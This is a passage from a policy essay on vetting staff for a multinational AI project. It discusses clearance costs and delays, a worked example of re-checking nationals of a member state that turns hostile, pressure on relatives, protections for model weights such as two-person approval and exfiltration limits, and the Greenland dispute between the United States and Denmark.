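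The weakness of this design is that managers who want a particular engineer might ignore the security advice. In Britain, similarly, the vetting service makes a recommendation and the employing department decides. In January 2025 the service recommended against clearing Peter Mandelson, the government's choice as ambassador to Washington, and the Foreign Office cleared him anyway, according to Elliott's *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role*. The House of Commons' Foreign Affairs Committee later found no audit trail for the decision and no evidence of the precautions meant to make it safe. The government suspended the Foreign Office's power to overrule the vetting service on 17 April 2026 and extended the suspension to all departments during a review, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

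An AI project competing with private companies for a few hundred people would face the same pressure. It could give the final decision to its security office, and require a director who wanted to overrule it to explain why in writing to all the members.

### What vetting costs and how long it takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most US government background investigations. According to DCSA (2025), the investigation for a Top Secret clearance costs $5,890 from 1 October 2026, or $6,240 including the decision on whether to grant it. Inquiries abroad add $990. At those prices, a project could clear 1,000 staff with foreign connections for about $7.2 million. Continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search official records for new problems, costs $83.40 a person each year, or $83,400 for all 1,000. The clearances and five years of continuous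 vetting would together cost less than 1% of the companies' pledges to the European Future AI Initiative.

The same notice lists separate prices for work that an international employer could do without police powers. An in-depth interview with the applicant costs $1,139, an interview with an acquaintance costs $424, and a search of public online material costs $280. One applicant interview, four acquaintance interviews and an online search would cost $3,115. A project that required a full national investigation and also ran these checks itself would pay a little over $10,000 per person.

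Delay would be a bigger problem than the fees. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which tracks reform of American vetting, shows that investigations for the most sensitive jobs fell from 157 days to 60. But the 60-day figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and the time officials take to decide. ClearanceJobs, a careers site, reports that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, with 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

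The improvement may not last. The number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter of the fiscal year. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between 2022 and 2025. It also checked a selection of the 2024 data used to oversee the process and judged more than 60% of it not reliable enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026).

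Britain publishes less about its vetting. Its vetting service aimed to complete 85% of Security Checks within 25 days and 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days. In November 2022 it met the Developed Vetting deadline in only 54% of cases, and renewals took 255 days on average, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023). In November 2025 a minister who was asked for current averages said the service was meeting its targets but gave no times (Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025)). Most checks below Developed Vetting cost employers about £60, according to *How much does security clearance cost in the UK?*, a page on the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs.

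Suppose the project hires an engineer on $300,000 a year who cannot start work until she is cleared. If her clearance takes 243 days, as it does for contractors, the project will pay her about $200,000 while she waits, nearly 28 times the price of investigating her. American agencies avoid much of this cost by letting about 80% of new staff start work after a preliminary check. An AI project could do the same for anyone whose first job did not involve the weights.

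The delay matters even more after a member turns hostile. At the same pace, new clearances for its nationals would take eight months, but the project would have to decide that morning who could access the weights, using the information it already had.

### A re-check of 150 people

Suppose the project has 1,000 staff, 150 of them nationals of a member that has just turned hostile. Two of the 150 work secretly for that government. The project re-reads its files and interviews all 150, and this quick re-check catches 70% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of loyal people. The average results, over many such cases, would be:

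| | Working for the hostile state | Loyal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.4 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| Passed | 0.6 | 133.2 | 133.8 |
| Total | 2 | 148 | 150 |

On average, the re-check flags about 16 people, of whom only about 1.4 are agents, because loyal staff far outnumber agents. If the project dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose about 15 innocent people and still have a 51% chance of missing at least one of the two agents, assuming that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching the other.

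In a 2003 report on lie detectors, the US National Research Council published a similar calculation for 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies. A polygraph set to catch 80% of the spies would fail 1,606 people, of whom 8 were spies. A more lenient setting would fail only about 40 people, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening employees. The project's result is better because spies are much more common in the group it re-checks, at one in 75 instead of one in 1,000. If it re-checked all 1,000 staff in the same way, it would flag about 101 people to catch the same 1.4 spies.

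The rates of 70% and 10% are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Martin and Mercer write that many personnel security practices have little basis in evidence. The hostile government would have had time to train its agents for the interview and give them consistent stories. A re-check would probably have to be very good to catch 70% of agents.

The result is still useful if the project treats it as a reason for caution, not proof of guilt. The project could move the 16 to work away from the model weights, on full pay, while investigators looked into them further. It would also have to assume that an agent might remain among the 134 who passed.

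The project could do better by first removing the hostile member's nationals from the most sensitive jobs. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 staff can reach the weights, and six of them are nationals of the hostile member. The hostile government would have tried to get its two agents into those jobs. If it succeeded, removing all six that morning would cut off both agents from the weights, whereas the re-check would catch both only about half the time. The project would lose 15% of the staff who can reach the weights, and the other 144 nationals could keep their ordinary jobs. The rule would be unfair to at least four loyal people, but it would harm them less if their contracts had described it in advance and protected their pay.

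### Pressure on relatives at home

A security clearance cannot rule out that a government will later threaten the holder's family. National vetting checks whether a foreign intelligence service could put pressure on an applicant through relatives. It has no reason to treat parents who live safely in the applicant's own country as a risk, because that country is doing the vetting. If the home state turns hostile, nearly all its nationals on the project become vulnerable at once, as the Turkish officers who refused to go home did in 2016.

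In the example, the hostile government starts with two agents. If it then threatened the families of the 148 loyal staff and one in 50 gave in, it would gain about three more agents, all of whom could have passed an honest re-check the week before.

A rule that ends the hostile member's nationals' access to the model weights on the first day also helps protect their families, because there is less to gain by threatening someone who can no longer copy anything. The nationals would still know the training methods, so some danger would remain.

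The project could also make it safer for staff to report threats. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extortion and planted job candidates among the ways states might attack AI companies. It recommends clear procedures for staff who receive threats, and says that people who could undermine security on their own may one day need special protection. An engineer whose mother was visited by the secret police should be able to tell the project without her home government finding out and without losing her salary. The project could offer to move close relatives of the few people with the most access, but it would have to do so early, because a hostile government could stop them from leaving.

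### Measures that need no vetting

Some protections don't depend on who the staff are or what their governments do. One is to require two people to approve any copying of the weights or any change to the system that guards them, as the US National Security Agency does for high-risk tasks. In a joint project, the two approvers should come from different member states, so that the two agents in the example couldn't approve each other's requests.

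Another is to limit how fast data can leave. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. A thief could send them out over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the system let no more than ten gigabytes a day leave the building, the theft would take 200 days, and somebody would probably notice. Nevo recommends such limits on every route to the weights. He also recommends that staff use the model through a controlled interface that never gives them the files, and that the few people who need freer access work on a network cut off from the outside.

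Dividing the work into compartments, so that few people see more than one part, would keep the person who maintains the storage from also learning the training methods. The project would need to check these compartments regularly because, as Martin and Mercer note, insiders typically acquire more access than their jobs gave them. It could test all these measures by letting a team attack the system with an employee's login, as Nevo wants American agencies to do to American companies. A joint project would need testers from several countries, since whoever finds a weakness learns how to exploit it.

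These measures have the advantage that they don't require accusing anyone and are already in place when a member turns hostile. They also reduce the number of people who need the strictest vetting, though not to zero, because whoever sets the data limits could also raise them.

Security at leading AI developers is not yet good enough against a determined government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, their current best practice falls short of Security Level 5, RAND's highest standard for protecting AI models, which means resisting the most capable states. Nevo thinks full-scale data centres at this level would cost tens of billions of dollars, thousands of times as much as vetting 1,000 people.

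Strict conditions can also drive away staff. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

### When the host or the largest member turns hostile

All four designs work best when the hostile member is small and the project can do without its nationals. The Greenland dispute shows how allies behave when the difficulty is with the strongest ally. In January 2026 President Donald Trump demanded that Denmark, a NATO ally, hand over Greenland, its self-governing Arctic territory. He wrote that anything less was "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026). Denmark and Greenland agreed to a working group with the United States. Ukrinform's *Danish intelligence names U.S. as potential security threat* reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had already named the United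 States as a potential threat to Danish security for the first time.

There is only thin evidence that this changed what allies shared. Oleniak, in *NATO curbs intelligence sharing with US over Greenland dispute*, cites anonymous sources in the British newspaper *The i Paper*, who said that some NATO officials had begun to hold intelligence back from the Americans. The headline of Fakti's *British The i Paper* (2026) goes well beyond those sources, saying that European countries had stopped sharing intelligence with Washington. Neither article mentions anyone questioning an American officer's clearance. The officials seem to have decided for themselves whom to tell.

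The effect of the Greenland dispute is hard to isolate because allies had other reasons for caution. Just Security describes allies limiting what they shared because of American strikes on boats near Venezuela. RUSI's *Intelligence sharing and NATO* quotes an analyst who called Washington's halt in sharing intelligence with Ukraine a "flashing amber light" for its partners.

Being the host gave Denmark little protection. American forces are in Greenland under a 1951 defence agreement, which since 2004 has required the United States to consult Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes there. The United States wanted to rewrite the agreement to remove all limits on its presence, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026). Jon Rahbek-Clemmensen, a Danish researcher, told Arctic Today that in Greenland his country was "home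 alone with the Americans".

Suppose such a dispute broke out while a joint AI project had its computers in the United States, with 600 American staff and 20 Danes. If the United States cleared everyone, it could shut the Danes out that day, and it would already hold their files. If each member cleared its own nationals, the Danes would keep their clearances, but American police would still control the road to the building, and American officials would decide on visas. If the project had its own clearance service, that service could keep trusting the Danes and declare all 600 Americans suspect, but neither decision would change who could enter the building, and the project would stop without the Americans.

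The other members might not even agree that the United States had turned hostile. A demand for a partner's territory is not a notice of withdrawal, and the United States would say it was strengthening the alliance. Even if the others all agreed, they could not outvote the United States under Forethought's draft treaty. A treaty could replace the vote with fixed triggers, such as a notice to leave or a refusal to let a partner's cleared staff into the building. The triggers would have to take effect without the host's help.

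Forethought proposes that a joint AI project keep its computers in at least two countries. If each site held a full copy of the model's weights, the smaller members could carry on after losing the American site, although the United States would still have its copy. If each site held only part of the weights, nobody could take the whole model by seizing one building, but any host could stop the work by switching off its part. A project whose strongest member was also the host would probably need full copies to protect the smaller members from being shut out, even though split weights would protect everyone better against theft. It would then have to vet a second set of administrators, guards and repair contractors for the second site.
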